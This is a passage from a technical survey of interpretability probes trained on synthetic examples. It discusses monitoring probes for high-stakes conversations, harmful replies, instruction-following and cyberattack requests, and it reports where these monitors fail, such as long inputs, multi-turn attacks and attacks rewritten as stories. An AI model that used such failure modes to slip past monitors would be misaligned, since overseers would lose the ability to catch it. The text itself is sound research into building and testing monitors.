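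An agent can also change one feature of an existing input and measure the effect. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) builds on MAIA's tools and includes an image editor for this purpose. A test of MAIA provides some evidence that such experiments work. The test used a classifier trained on computer-generated images in which each of four dog breeds usually appeared against its own kind of background. Without seeing any images from a balanced set, MAIA examined 50 neurons and selected 22 that it judged to respond to a breed regardless of background. A new classifier using only those 22 had an accuracy of 83.7% on images with different pairings, compared with 73.1% for the original network and 75.7% for 22 neurons chosen by a standard statistical method.

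Automation can also leave a better record of how a concept was defined. Researchers often don't state their definition, as the work on hate speech shows, and a person who picks examples by intuition may not be able to reconstruct the rule afterwards. A generator needs a written request, which the analyst can save with every example the generator produces. The request may still leave the definition open, as with "backstab", but the saved examples show how the generator interpreted it.

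These advantages depend on the generator following the request. MAIA's image tools sometimes failed to make the requested edit. Requests to remove something were less reliable than requests to replace it, so the researchers had to tell the agent to request replacements, such as a plain shirt instead of a bow tie. A language model asked to change only the name on a CV might also change an adjective, but unwanted changes are easier to detect in text than in images, because a simple program can list every word that differs between the two versions.

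## Experiments on probes trained with examples written by language models

Even if a language model writes exactly what it was asked for, its texts may differ from the ones a probe later classifies. A few studies have measured how much this difference matters in monitoring, where a developer runs a probe on a chat model's conversations to flag risky ones. Developers often train such probes on generated examples because labelled real conversations are scarce for the concepts they most want to detect.

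### High-stakes conversations written by GPT-4o

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B to recognise conversations in which a mistake could have serious real-world consequences. When they asked GPT-4o directly for examples, the texts relied too heavily on a few telltale words, so they split the work into stages. GPT-4o first wrote pairs of situations, one high-stakes and one low-stakes, for a given topic, type of user and type of harm. In one pair, a teacher discovers illegal dumping at sea, and another teacher's class loses interest in composting. GPT-4o then wrote a message for each situation, keeping the two as similar as possible, in varied tones, lengths, languages and styles. It also rated the stakes of each message from 1 to 10, and the researchers dropped messages with middling ratings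 and those with the most telltale words, which left about 8,000.

The best probe had an AUROC above 0.99 on held-out messages from this set. On six outside datasets, including medical notes and social media posts about mental health, its mean AUROC was 0.916. The researchers also trained probes on one language, tone, length or style and tested them on the others, and found no significant effect on accuracy. That test could only cover the variation they had asked GPT-4o to produce. The outside datasets differed in many other ways, such as vocabulary and the number of turns, and their average lengths ranged from 23 to 804 tokens, compared with 99 for the generated messages.

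The filter also left in some words that hinted at the label. The probe classified a harmless question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, but no longer did so when the researchers deleted "emergency". Still, a classifier that used only word statistics did much worse than the probe on the outside datasets, so the probe had learned more than which words go with each label.

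The figure of 0.916 may be too high, because GPT-4o also labelled the outside datasets and the researchers again removed the ambiguous cases. To check for errors that GPT-4o might have made in both sets of labels, the researchers labelled a sample themselves. They agreed with GPT-4o on 87% of the texts and with each other on 78%. Removing the ambiguous cases is harder to justify, since a monitor in use has to classify those too. Even with those cases removed, the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes conversations at a threshold that flagged 1% of the others.

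Adding just 32 examples from the outside datasets to the training data improved the probes. Even with 256 outside examples, a probe trained on both generated and outside examples did better than one trained on the outside examples alone.

### How many examples a concept needs

Studies differ on how many examples a probe needs. Liu and colleagues found that ten examples per dataset worked about as well as 800 for training truth probes. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) trained probes to detect attributes of a chatbot's user, and their performance levelled off only at about 300 to 500 generated conversations per subcategory. The studies used different concepts, models and methods, so it is hard to tell what causes the difference.

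Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, a single-author preprint from October, compared three concepts under the same conditions:

- A *high-stakes* situation, with four of the test datasets from McKenzie and colleagues.
- A *harmful* reply, which could plausibly injure a person who followed it. In three of the four test sets, the same request appears with a harmful and a harmless reply, so a probe that recognises only the topic scores at chance.
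- A reply that follows the user's *instruction*. Each of the six test sets shows one way of failing, such as refusing a harmless question, contradicting a supplied document, or answering the previous question again.

Four language models wrote the training examples: Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Nemotron-3-Ultra-550B. Each received a general prompt, which defined the concept and gave one example, and a detailed prompt, which added a paragraph describing the kinds of conversation in the test sets. Checkervarty trained probes on 10 to 590 of the resulting examples, with eight random draws for most training-set sizes. Checkervarty ran most experiments on Gemma 3 27B and used three smaller models as a check. The probe gives each token a linear score and averages the scores, weighting higher ones more.

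Plotting the AUROC against the number of examples n gives a learning curve. Checkervarty fitted each one with the formula

A(n) = L + (U − L) / (1 + (m/n)ᵏ)

Here L is where the curve starts, U is the level it approaches, and k controls how steeply it rises. The half-gain size m is the number of examples at which the probe has made half its total gain, because the fraction equals (U − L)/2 when n = m. Suppose two probes start at 0.50 and approach 0.90, with k = 1. With 80 examples, a probe with a half-gain size of 20 has an AUROC of 0.82, and one with a half-gain size of 160 has an AUROC of 0.63.

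The median half-gain size was 22 examples for high-stakes situations, 22 for harmful replies and 164 for instruction following. The table also shows the mean AUROC on Gemma 3 27B, averaged over the four generators. The ceiling is the score of probes trained on examples from the test sets.

| Concept | General prompt, 80 examples | General prompt, 590 | Detailed prompt, 80 | Detailed prompt, 590 | Ceiling |
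| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High-stakes | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Harmful | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.89 | at least 0.98 |
| Instruction | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

Checkervarty then examined why half-gain size differed across 383 curves. The concept and the test set together accounted for 42 to 45% of the variance (on a logarithmic scale), and most of that came from the concept. The generator, the probed model and the level of detail in the prompt together accounted for less than 10%. About half of the variance remained unexplained, and much of that was noise from the random draws.

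The choice of generator still matters. Among the instruction curves alone, it explained 22 to 25% of the variance, slightly more than the test set did. The analysis leaves out 68 curves that were too flat to have a half-gain size, and 49 of these came from instruction sets with which the probe never did better than chance. So the median of 164 describes only the instruction sets from which the probe learned something. Many individual estimates are also rough, since a third of the curves that did rise have a 95% interval for m spanning more than a factor of ten.

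### More examples or better ones

A probe with a small half-gain size needs few examples to get close to its final level, but that level may still be poor. With the general prompt, 590 examples gave instruction probes a mean AUROC of only 0.71, although the model's activations contain enough information for a ceiling of 0.98. More examples reduce noise, as in the 1/N law for CAVs with random negatives, but they don't correct a wrong target. The clearest case is Llama with the general prompt, where instruction probes fell from 0.78 with 80 examples to 0.71 with 590, as one would expect if the extra examples brought the probe closer to the wrong direction. DeepSeek's curve was still rising at 590 examples, so not every generator had reached its limit.

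The detailed prompt raised the instruction score at 590 examples by 0.14 to 0.18 for three generators and by 0.03 for Nemotron. It added little or nothing for harmful replies. Apparently, the generators could write suitable examples of harmful replies from the definition alone, but their examples did not cover all the ways a reply can fail to follow an instruction.

The generator explains almost none of the variance in the fitted curves' final level U. But U is often extrapolated, and differences between generators can be large at the number of examples an analyst actually uses. With 590 examples, instruction probes trained on DeepSeek's texts scored 0.93 and those trained on Nemotron's scored 0.71. The best generator also depends on the number of examples. With 80, probes trained on Llama's texts scored 0.80 and those trained on DeepSeek's scored 0.72.

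In a further experiment, Checkervarty changed the example set but kept the concept, the generator and the probed model fixed. Claude Opus 5 read the data for a test set and wrote five prompts for it, each about 500 words long. One prompt aimed to reproduce the test set, and the other four varied features such as the topic or the length of the conversation. DeepSeek then wrote 600 examples from each prompt. The five probes for a test set in which the assistant repeats its answer to an earlier question differed by up to 0.23 in AUROC, while the five for a similar test set with supplied documents differed by only 0.01. Prompts that stayed close to the test set had half-gain sizes within a factor of about 1.2 of one another, so the wording affected the quality of the examples far more than the number needed.

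Mixing examples from different generators can help too. Checkervarty combined sets of 50 high-stakes examples, each set written by a different model from the general prompt. The mean AUROC rose from 0.84 with one generator to 0.94 with all four, higher than with 590 examples from any single generator using that prompt. A plausible reason is that the four sets share the concept but not their generators' stylistic habits. Mixing made almost no difference for harmful replies, and for instruction following the mixture did worse than Llama's examples alone on four of the six test sets.

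For all these scores, Checkervarty used real labelled examples from the same sources as the test sets, between 290 and 1,908 per concept, to decide when to stop training each probe. An analyst with only generated examples might stop training at a worse point.

### Why instruction probes need more examples

The instruction test sets cover six kinds of conversation, while those for the other concepts cover four each, so instruction probes might need more examples simply because they have more to learn. Checkervarty tested this by sorting the generated examples by the test set they were written for. For each kind, it trained separate probes on examples of that kind only, on the whole mixture, and on the mixture without that kind, then compared the results using three statistics.

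- R is the half-gain size for the mixture divided by the half-gain size for the kind alone. If examples of other kinds are as useful as its own, R is 1. If they are useless, R equals the number of kinds, because only one example in six (or four) helps.
- G is the gain from the mixture without the kind, as a share of the gain from the whole mixture.
- T, the transfer AUROC, is the score of a probe trained on one kind and tested on the others from the same source.

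Checkervarty repeated the test with "real" examples, taken from the same sources as the test sets, although one of these sources is synthetic and others contain rewritten or templated replies. The table gives medians, with generated examples first and real ones second.

| Concept | Half-gain size, own kind only | R | G | T |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High-stakes | 7 / 12 | 1.2 / 1.5 | 0.95 / 0.95 | 0.98 / 0.87 |
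| Harmful | 7 / 9 | 2.1 / 2.5 | 0.90 / 0.76 | 0.86 / 0.75 |
| Instruction | 11 / 17 | 5.3 / 4.7 | 0.67 / 0.51 | 0.80 / 0.59 |

A single kind of instruction failure is therefore not much harder to learn than a single kind of high-stakes situation. Instruction failures differ in that a probe learns little about the other kinds from examples of one. Checkervarty calls this coverage and attributes to it 79% of the gap in half-gain size on generated examples and 66% on real ones, again on a logarithmic scale.

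The result makes sense given what the examples have in common. Dangerous surgery and a tornado warning both involve possible injury or death, so a probe can detect much of the same content in each. Whether a reply follows an instruction, however, depends on its relation to the request. A needless refusal and an answer to the wrong question are both failures, but they may share nothing else that a linear probe can use. The same difficulty came up with bias, which also concerns a relation.

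Three concepts are too few to show how general the pattern is, and results for individual kinds vary widely. For instruction following, R ranged from 1.1 to 266 across combinations of generator and kind. The generated test excluded one kind, exaggeration, because the sorting found only one to eight positive examples for it. A positive example for this kind is a plain answer without exaggeration, which may be hard to distinguish from a good answer in any other kind.

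### Whether generated examples flatter the probe

Transfer looked better on generated examples than on real ones for all three concepts, possibly because the kinds of example a language model writes resemble one another more than real kinds do. A single generator may use similar phrases in every failure it writes, whether a needless refusal or a wrong answer. A probe could then learn these phrases from one kind of failure and recognise them in another. This explanation is inferred from the numbers, and the study does not test it directly.

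Checkervarty's appendix also reports how the same probes scored on the real test sets, again for kinds they had not been trained on.

| Concept | Trained and tested on generated examples | Trained on generated, tested on real test sets | Trained on real, tested on real test sets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High-stakes | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Harmful | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Instruction | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.63 |

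The first two columns describe the same probes, whose scores fall by 0.13 to 0.18 when only the test examples change. In the last two columns, generated and real training examples give similar results for harmful replies and instruction following. So the high transfer on generated examples comes largely from an easier test. A researcher who trains and tests a probe on one model's texts will probably overestimate how widely it works, as the results of McKenzie and colleagues also suggest.

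It is unclear why the generated test is easier. The generated examples of different kinds of instruction failure may be too similar to each other, or each example may be more explicit than a real one. The real examples may also exaggerate the differences between kinds, because they come from separate datasets with their own formats. For instance, the real refusals follow a template, and a probe trained on them was close to chance on every other kind of instruction failure.

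Research on repetition in language models' writing only weakly supports the inference. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) compared answers to 100 open-ended requests and found that individual models repeat themselves and different models often write very similar texts. But *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) argues that, without human answers for comparison, the study cannot show that the models' texts are more alike than people's would be. Both papers also deal mainly with answers to the same request, whereas Checkervarty's generators wrote each kind from a different description. The prompts also asked for diverse examples, and the general prompt listed openings to avoid.

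The flattering test has a practical cost. Checkervarty suggests estimating R from the transfer score with the formula

R ≈ 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T)

where K is the number of kinds. This gives 1 when transfer is perfect and K when it is at chance. Multiplying the result by the half-gain size of a single kind, about 7 to 17 examples, gives the half-gain size to expect for the whole mixture. With real examples, the estimate was within a factor of two of the measured R for 12 of 14 kinds. With generated ones, which are all that an analyst may have, it was that close for 8 of 13. For instruction following, the median estimate from generated examples was 3.0 and the median measured value was 6.3 (a median over kinds, which is why it differs from the 5.3 above). An analyst who relied on the estimate would plan for about half as many examples as needed.

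### Short training examples and long inputs

Generators usually write short texts because researchers ask for them. Checkervarty's general prompt limits each message to four sentences, and the longest messages in the GPT-4o set have about 200 words. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested probes on much longer inputs. They trained the probes on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Most of the 3,175 training examples were short. Cybersecurity experts had selected and labelled the short attacks, so the results concern the length of the texts, not whether a model wrote them. For the long tests, the researchers placed harmful requests among large amounts of ordinary code. They built harmless long inputs in a similar way, and these averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

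| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long inputs flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear, average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention, also trained on long inputs | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Attention within short windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |

The linear probe in the first row averages its scores over all tokens, which explains its failure. Suppose an attack contains 100 tokens that each score 5, and every other token scores −1. With 100 other tokens, the average is 2 and the probe flags the input, but with 900,000 the average is almost exactly −1 and the probe misses the attack. An attention probe learns which tokens should count for more, but training on short examples had apparently not taught it to ignore so much irrelevant text.

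The linear probes in the second row were trained in the same way as those in the first, but they scored each text by the highest moving average of its token scores instead of the overall average. They missed very few long attacks, so the direction learned from short examples could still detect them. However, they raised many false alarms, because a very long text contains many passages and any one of them can score highly enough to trigger the probe.

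Training on long inputs solved most of the problem for attention probes, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. Kramár and colleagues got similar results by training only on short examples, using a probe that calculates attention within windows of ten tokens and takes the highest result. The deception probes of Yoo and Skapars also improved with a better procedure and the same examples.

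Even with a better procedure, the probe with short windows missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns and 42% of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as part of a story. Only 41 of the training examples had several turns, and none were stories. The researchers conclude that broad generalisation requires both a suitable probe and varied training examples. They don't name a best design because many of their results have wide error margins.

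### Detection and explanation

All of these studies judge a probe by whether it classifies new texts correctly. An automated interpreter usually has to determine something else, such as whether a model refuses a request because it represents the situation as high-stakes. The answer depends on the CAV's direction and the model's gradient, and none of the studies measures how that answer changes with the training examples.

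One of Checkervarty's results suggests that it might change a lot. Taking the difference of means for each kind of conversation gives one direction per kind. For high-stakes situations, the four directions counted as 3.4 to 4.0 effective directions, where 4 means all perpendicular and 1 means all the same. Sampling noise probably explains part of this spread. Yet a direction from one kind separated the generated examples of another with an AUROC of 0.95. So an interpreter that wrote only clinical notes and one that wrote only tool-calling conversations could get two good detectors and two almost perpendicular CAVs. Two such CAVs can have opposite sensitivities, as in the earlier example with two activations, and the interpreters would then disagree about whether high stakes make the model more likely to refuse.

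The studies also fix the meaning of each concept in advance. Checkervarty's generators all received the same definition of a harmful reply, so the experiments don't show what happens when one interpreter counts financial harm and another counts only physical injury. Checkervarty has released the generated examples, so someone could begin to test the other question by fitting a CAV to each kind of high-stakes conversation and comparing the TCAV scores for refusal.

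## Checks that separate a concept from an accident of its examples

If two CAVs for high-stakes situations give different results for refusals, an analyst has to work out whether either one represents that concept. Researchers have several checks for this, each for a different problem, so a probe can pass one and still fail the others. The probe may be flexible enough to learn any labels, its examples may contain a confound, another reasonable set of examples might give a different result, or the model might not use the direction the probe found.

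### Probes that can learn any labels

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested how much of a probe's accuracy could come from memorisation. Their probes predicted the part of speech of each word in a sentence from the activations of ELMo, an older language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same in every sentence, so "dog" might always be tagged as a verb. Because the tags are random, a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

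| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |

The two probes do equally well on the real task, but the neural network can also memorise arbitrary labels, so its 97.3% accuracy is weaker evidence that the activations encode grammar. When Hewitt and Liang shrank the network's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10, selectivity rose to 16.6 points and accuracy barely changed.

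Later work disputes the choice of random labels. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that giving each word a fixed tag makes the control task unlike real language, where "love" can be a noun or a verb. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a new kind of probe appeared least selective by this measure, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that high accuracy on random labels can come only from the probe.

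The simplest control for a concept probe is to train a second probe on shuffled positive and negative labels. Suppose every swearing comment in the example set is short and every clean one is long. The real probe might have an AUROC of 0.99 on new comments and the shuffled-label probe 0.50. The real probe may still detect only length, although *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats high selectivity, meaning a large gap between the two scores, as a sign that the activations encode the target property.

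A control can also target one suspected confound. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning would lead to a correct answer when inserted into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels only among activations from the same position, which preserves the success rate at each position. All 50 probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in one model and 0.263 in the other.

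An analyst could do the same for length by shuffling labels among comments of the same length. Suppose half of the comments are short, and 90% of the short ones and 10% of the long ones contain swearing. A probe that detects only length has an AUROC of 0.90 before and after the shuffle, while a probe that detects swearing scores lower afterward. But if all the short comments contain swearing and none of the long ones do, the shuffle changes nothing, and every probe has a selectivity of zero. No control can separate swearing from length in that set, so the analyst needs new examples.

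### Confounds in the examples

Matched negatives share a suspected confound with the positives. For example, the prompt collection XSTest pairs unsafe requests such as "How can I kill a person?" with safe ones such as "How can I kill a Python process?" Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes for unsafe requests on these prompts in four language models. The probes had an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.93 on kinds of prompt left out of training. A classifier that used only the text reached at most 0.73, and prompt length alone gave 0.51.

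The probes did worse on OR-Bench, an independently built set of toxic prompts and harmless prompts that sound harmful. Their AUROC fell to between 0.67 and 0.84, compared with 0.64 for the text classifier. They flagged 29 to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful, but at most 3% of ordinary instructions. Tsatsos concludes that the probes partly detect the appearance of harm. The matched prompts made individual words such as "kill" less useful to the probes, but apparently left other signs of danger they could use. Some of the false alarms may be labelling errors, since the labels come from the benchmark's moderation process.

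XSTest also uses alarming words in its unsafe prompts, so it contains few harmful requests in harmless language. To separate a concept from a confound completely, an analyst needs examples with both, with neither, and with each alone, as in the hiring example. The AUROC should then be high within each level of the confound, for instance among comments with swearing and among comments without it.

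Matched pairs can leave the most important confound in place. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a toxicity probe on toxic sentences and detoxified versions of the same sentences. They argue that the probe has to isolate "the latent intent to harm" because the topic stays the same. But detoxifying a sentence usually changes its rude words, so those words also separate the two groups very well.

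Their own results support this objection. They used a transcoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder and re-expresses a layer's computation as features, most of them inactive for any given text. Two features from the first layer of Google's Gemma 2 2B explained much of the toxicity probe's score. One activates on insults about mental capacity and the other on expletives and slurs. A model may recognise hostile intent partly from such words, so this doesn't prove that the probe only detects keywords. Testing the probe on a polite insult and a friendly expletive would be more informative.

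The truth probe had a similar problem, even though Palit and colleagues had combined statements about cities, translations and other facts so that it would not depend on topic. They call one of its most informative features a falsehood detector, but it responds to the names of cities and countries. "The capital of Japan is Tokyo" and "The capital of Japan is Osaka" both contain such names, so the feature alone can hardly separate the true statement from the false one.

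An analyst can also compare the probe with simple baselines, which need no such tracing. The analyst trains one classifier on length, one on topic and one on word counts, then tests them and the probe on the same new examples. Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand (2026), in *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, did this with sentences from company reports and news articles, which experts had labelled by topic. The table gives accuracies for word counts and for the best linear probe.

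| Topic | Word counts | Linear probe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Environmental | 88.3% | 95.1% |
| Social | 86.5% | 92.2% |
| Governance | 85.6% | 86.4% |

The environmental probe must use more than word counts, but there is almost no evidence that the governance probe does. The set included sentences with misleading keywords, such as "green" in a sentence about a traffic light. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), word counts alone reached an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.98 for toxicity and for jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safety rules). They did less well for sentiment, where a phrase like "not bad" is praise.

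The baseline also needs enough examples, or the probe can look better than it is. In the same study, word counts reached 0.90 for toxicity with about 5,000 labelled texts but only 0.84 with 500. Beating the baselines rules out only the confounds they can detect. A word count cannot recognise a professor's style or an obedient tone, which a probe might use.

### Several example sets for one concept

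Refitting the probe on other examples from the same source is a useful but weak check. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) trained part-of-speech probes separately on two halves of one dataset and used each to trace how the concept developed during a model's training. The two histories had a median rank correlation of 0.93 across layers, which shows that the result depends little on how the sentences were split. But both halves share the dataset's confounds, so their agreement doesn't rule out that the probes learned a confound instead of the concept.

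A new dataset is a harder test. *From Signals to Transfer* (2026), which studies probes for a model's uncertainty, found a clear drop in performance on new datasets and advises against choosing a probe only by its score on familiar data. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) tested probes for hidden concepts more systematically, training one under each combination of prompt and training condition and testing it under all the others. The same idea works for competing definitions of a concept:

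1. Write several definitions of the concept before fitting any probe.
2. Have a different person or language model build an example set for each definition. If possible, have two authors work on each one, so that the effect of the author can be separated from that of the definition.
3. Fit a probe to each set with the same layer, tokens, method and number of examples. Repeat this with resampled examples to measure the noise.
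4. Test every probe on held-out examples from every set.
5. Compute the TCAV score of every CAV on the same inputs.
6. Report all the AUROCs, the range of TCAV scores and the examples themselves.

Suppose a company uses a network to rate a chatbot's replies and wants to know whether it rewards sycophancy. One definition is praising the user, another is giving up a correct answer when the user objects, and a third is endorsing the user's opinion. A language model writes the first set, a person writes the second, and the third comes from real conversations. With invented numbers, the results might look like this:

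| Training set | AUROC on praise | AUROC on giving in | AUROC on endorsement | TCAV score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Praise | 0.98 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| Giving in | 0.58 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| Endorsement | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.35 |

Each probe works well on its own kind of example, so an analyst with only one set would see nothing wrong. Moving along the praise direction raises the rating of 90% of replies, while moving along either of the others lowers it for most. If resampling the examples changes each score by no more than 0.05, noise cannot explain the difference. The mean TCAV score of 0.50 hides this difference and would suggest that sycophancy has no consistent effect on the rating.

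But the praise set is also the only one that a language model wrote. The company could ask a person to write a second praise set and train a new CAV on it. A TCAV score near 0.90 would support the conclusion that the network rewards praise. A score near 0.30 would suggest that the first CAV reflected the language model's style.

Agreement between the sets could still come from a shared confound, such as sycophantic replies being longer, so the baselines and a range of authors remain necessary.

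*Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* recommends that developers of new interpretability methods publish an analysis of how much their results depend on the dataset. An analyst applying an existing method could do the same for each finding, since the dependence may differ greatly between concepts.

### Whether the model uses the direction

To test whether a direction affects the output, researchers steer the model along it or ablate it. Ablation removes the part of the activations that lies along the CAV. For a CAV v of length 1, it replaces the activations a with

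a − (v · a)v

If the output changes more with the tested direction than with random ones, the model's later layers respond to that direction. This is stronger evidence than a probe's accuracy, but it does not confirm that the direction's name describes it correctly. For example, suppose an analyst is testing the earlier filter, whose score is hostility minus profanity. The analyst takes the CAV from sweary insults and neutral text, which points along (2, 3), and calls it "hostility".

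An average sweary insult, at (2, 3), has a score of −1. Ablating the CAV moves it to (0, 0) and raises its score to 0. Removing only the hostility would move it to (0, 3) and lower its score to −3, so the analyst is wrong to conclude from the ablation that removing hostility raises the score. The ablation does change the output, but most of its effect comes from removing the profanity.

Changing the input can show that a CAV has been given the wrong name. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) describes a test in which a person uses an explanation to predict how the model will respond to an intervention. If the CAV (2, 3) represents hostility, a polite insult should have a higher value along it than friendly swearing. The prediction fails, because the polite insult at (2, 0) has a value of 1.1 and the friendly swearing at (0, 3) has a value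 of 2.5.

Palit and colleagues also removed the features behind their probes. For each prompt, they traced which features contributed to the probe's score and which to the model's choice of the next token. They then removed the features that appeared in only one of the two groups, or in both. These are the results for toxicity in Gemma 2 2B:

| Features removed | Probe score | Prompts with a different next token |
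| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 102.5 | 0% |
| Those behind the probe score only | 41.3 | 0% |
| Those behind the next token only | 101.8 | 100% |
| Those behind both | 36.5 | 38% |

Palit and colleagues conclude that the model represents toxicity and generates text through largely separate mechanisms. This result partly follows from the design, because the second row excludes every feature that the tracing linked to the next token. The measure also misses changes in less likely tokens and in the rest of the reply. Still, the experiment shows that a probe's score can fall by more than half without an immediate effect on the output. The separation was weaker for truth, where removing the features linked only to the probe score changed the next token in 25% of prompts.

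An ablation that has no effect is also hard to interpret. *Foundational Challenges* points out that backup components may take over when researchers remove the main ones, so the test can miss information that the model normally uses.

### Growing an example set

All of these checks start from a concept someone has already thought of. *Foundational Challenges* considers the opposite problem, in which the example set omits something the model uses. A dataset containing every relevant concept would solve this, and a language model's original training data might come close. But searching all of that data would take far too much computation, so the paper proposes starting with a small seed dataset and gradually adding inputs likely to contain new concepts the model uses for its predictions.

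The paper gives no algorithm, but an analyst could fit probes for the known concepts, use their scores to predict the model's output, and look for inputs where these predictions fail. The analyst would then add those inputs to the dataset, label whatever they have in common, and repeat. In the rating example, replies with unexpectedly high ratings might contain apologies, which none of the three definitions covered.

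The closest later attempts extend a list of concepts instead of a dataset. *Explain via Any Concept* (2024) searches for missing concepts when the ones a user chose cannot reproduce an image classifier's accuracy. For a bird called the yellow-breasted chat, the search added "tree" from one list and "melodious song" from another list written by a language model. A photograph contains no song, so the added concept can improve the fit without correctly describing what the classifier detects.

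*AnyBottle* also works in rounds, starting with concepts chosen by a simple rule and then using the current classifier's blind spots to find what is still missing. The names are a weak point here too. One concept named "gas-station fuel nozzle" also responds to what look like chainsaw handles.

Neither method fully solves the problem for concept probes, because probes need positive and negative examples of whatever the search finds. Feldhus and Kopf point out that human-labeled datasets also tend to exclude concepts that people would not notice. A search guided by the model's unexplained outputs could find some of these concepts, but someone would still have to interpret the examples.

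### Checks that need examples of their own

Matched negatives, cross-tests and rewritten inputs all use examples that someone chose, and those examples can have confounds too. The problem is especially serious when one language model writes all the examples. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) uses a language model to write both the sentences that show a concept and the neutral sentences for comparison. One of its prompts asks for a sentence that "strongly exhibits" the concept. If the same model also wrote a probe's training examples, such a test could share the training examples' bias towards obvious cases.

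Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *What are They Thinking?*, take more precautions. They use GPT-4o to rewrite each of a set of sentences from old books twice, once with a concept such as ambition and once without it. Both versions copy the original sentence's structure, so structure should reveal little about the label. GPT-4o then labels all the examples again, and the researchers keep only the pairs whose two labels differ. They revise the labelling prompt until GPT-4o's labels match people's on more than 90% of at least 360 examples.

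The human labels limit how far GPT-4o's own idea of ambition can shape the dataset. An error rate just below 10% would be harmless if the errors were random, but it would still bias the dataset if GPT-4o often mistook any stated goal for ambition. In one published pair, the positive example is about reaching a million followers within a year, and the negative one is about wanting followers to see something. A probe could separate the two by the number or the deadline instead of by ambition.

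Even explanations of a probe's internal features depend on the examples used. When Palit and colleagues studied toxicity, they described one first-layer feature as responding to expletives and slurs. The same feature also appeared for 87 of 100 film reviews, positive and negative alike, and they described it in that case as detecting the style of a review. Each description fits the texts it is based on, so anyone who had studied only one dataset would have had no reason to doubt it.

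Two example sets are less likely to share a confound if different authors write them independently. If each author independently has a 10% chance of introducing a particular confound, the probability that both sets contain it is 1%. If one author writes both sets and repeats any confound from the first in the second, the probability is 10%. For two language models, the figure is probably somewhere in between, since different models often write similar texts. A person who has seen the concept's definition but not the first example set is a better second author.

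Natural data help because nobody wrote them with the probe in mind. Hazenoot and colleagues' sentences from company reports, for instance, cannot contain patterns that a generator produces when asked for examples of "governance". But natural texts have their own confounds and may contain few cases in which the concept or the confound appears without the other. Examples written for the probe can supply those cases, and natural texts can be used to check whether the result holds beyond the written examples.

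Fixing predictions in advance guards against selective reporting. An automated interpreter can build ten example sets for a few cents and report only the one with the clearest result. If each set independently has a 5% chance of passing a test by accident, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will pass. The interpreter should therefore record its definitions, test and expected result before it sees any scores, and report every set it tries. For the rating network, it might predict that adding a compliment to a reply raises the rating even when the facts stay the same. Another author would then write the pairs of replies, with and without the compliment.

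The choice of examples also matters less when the claim is narrow. An interpreter can show that the network gives higher ratings to replies with compliments by using pairs of replies with and without a compliment, and any reader can judge whether the pairs are fair. Showing that the network rewards sycophancy also requires persuading the reader that compliments are a good example of sycophancy, which can't be settled by measuring the network.
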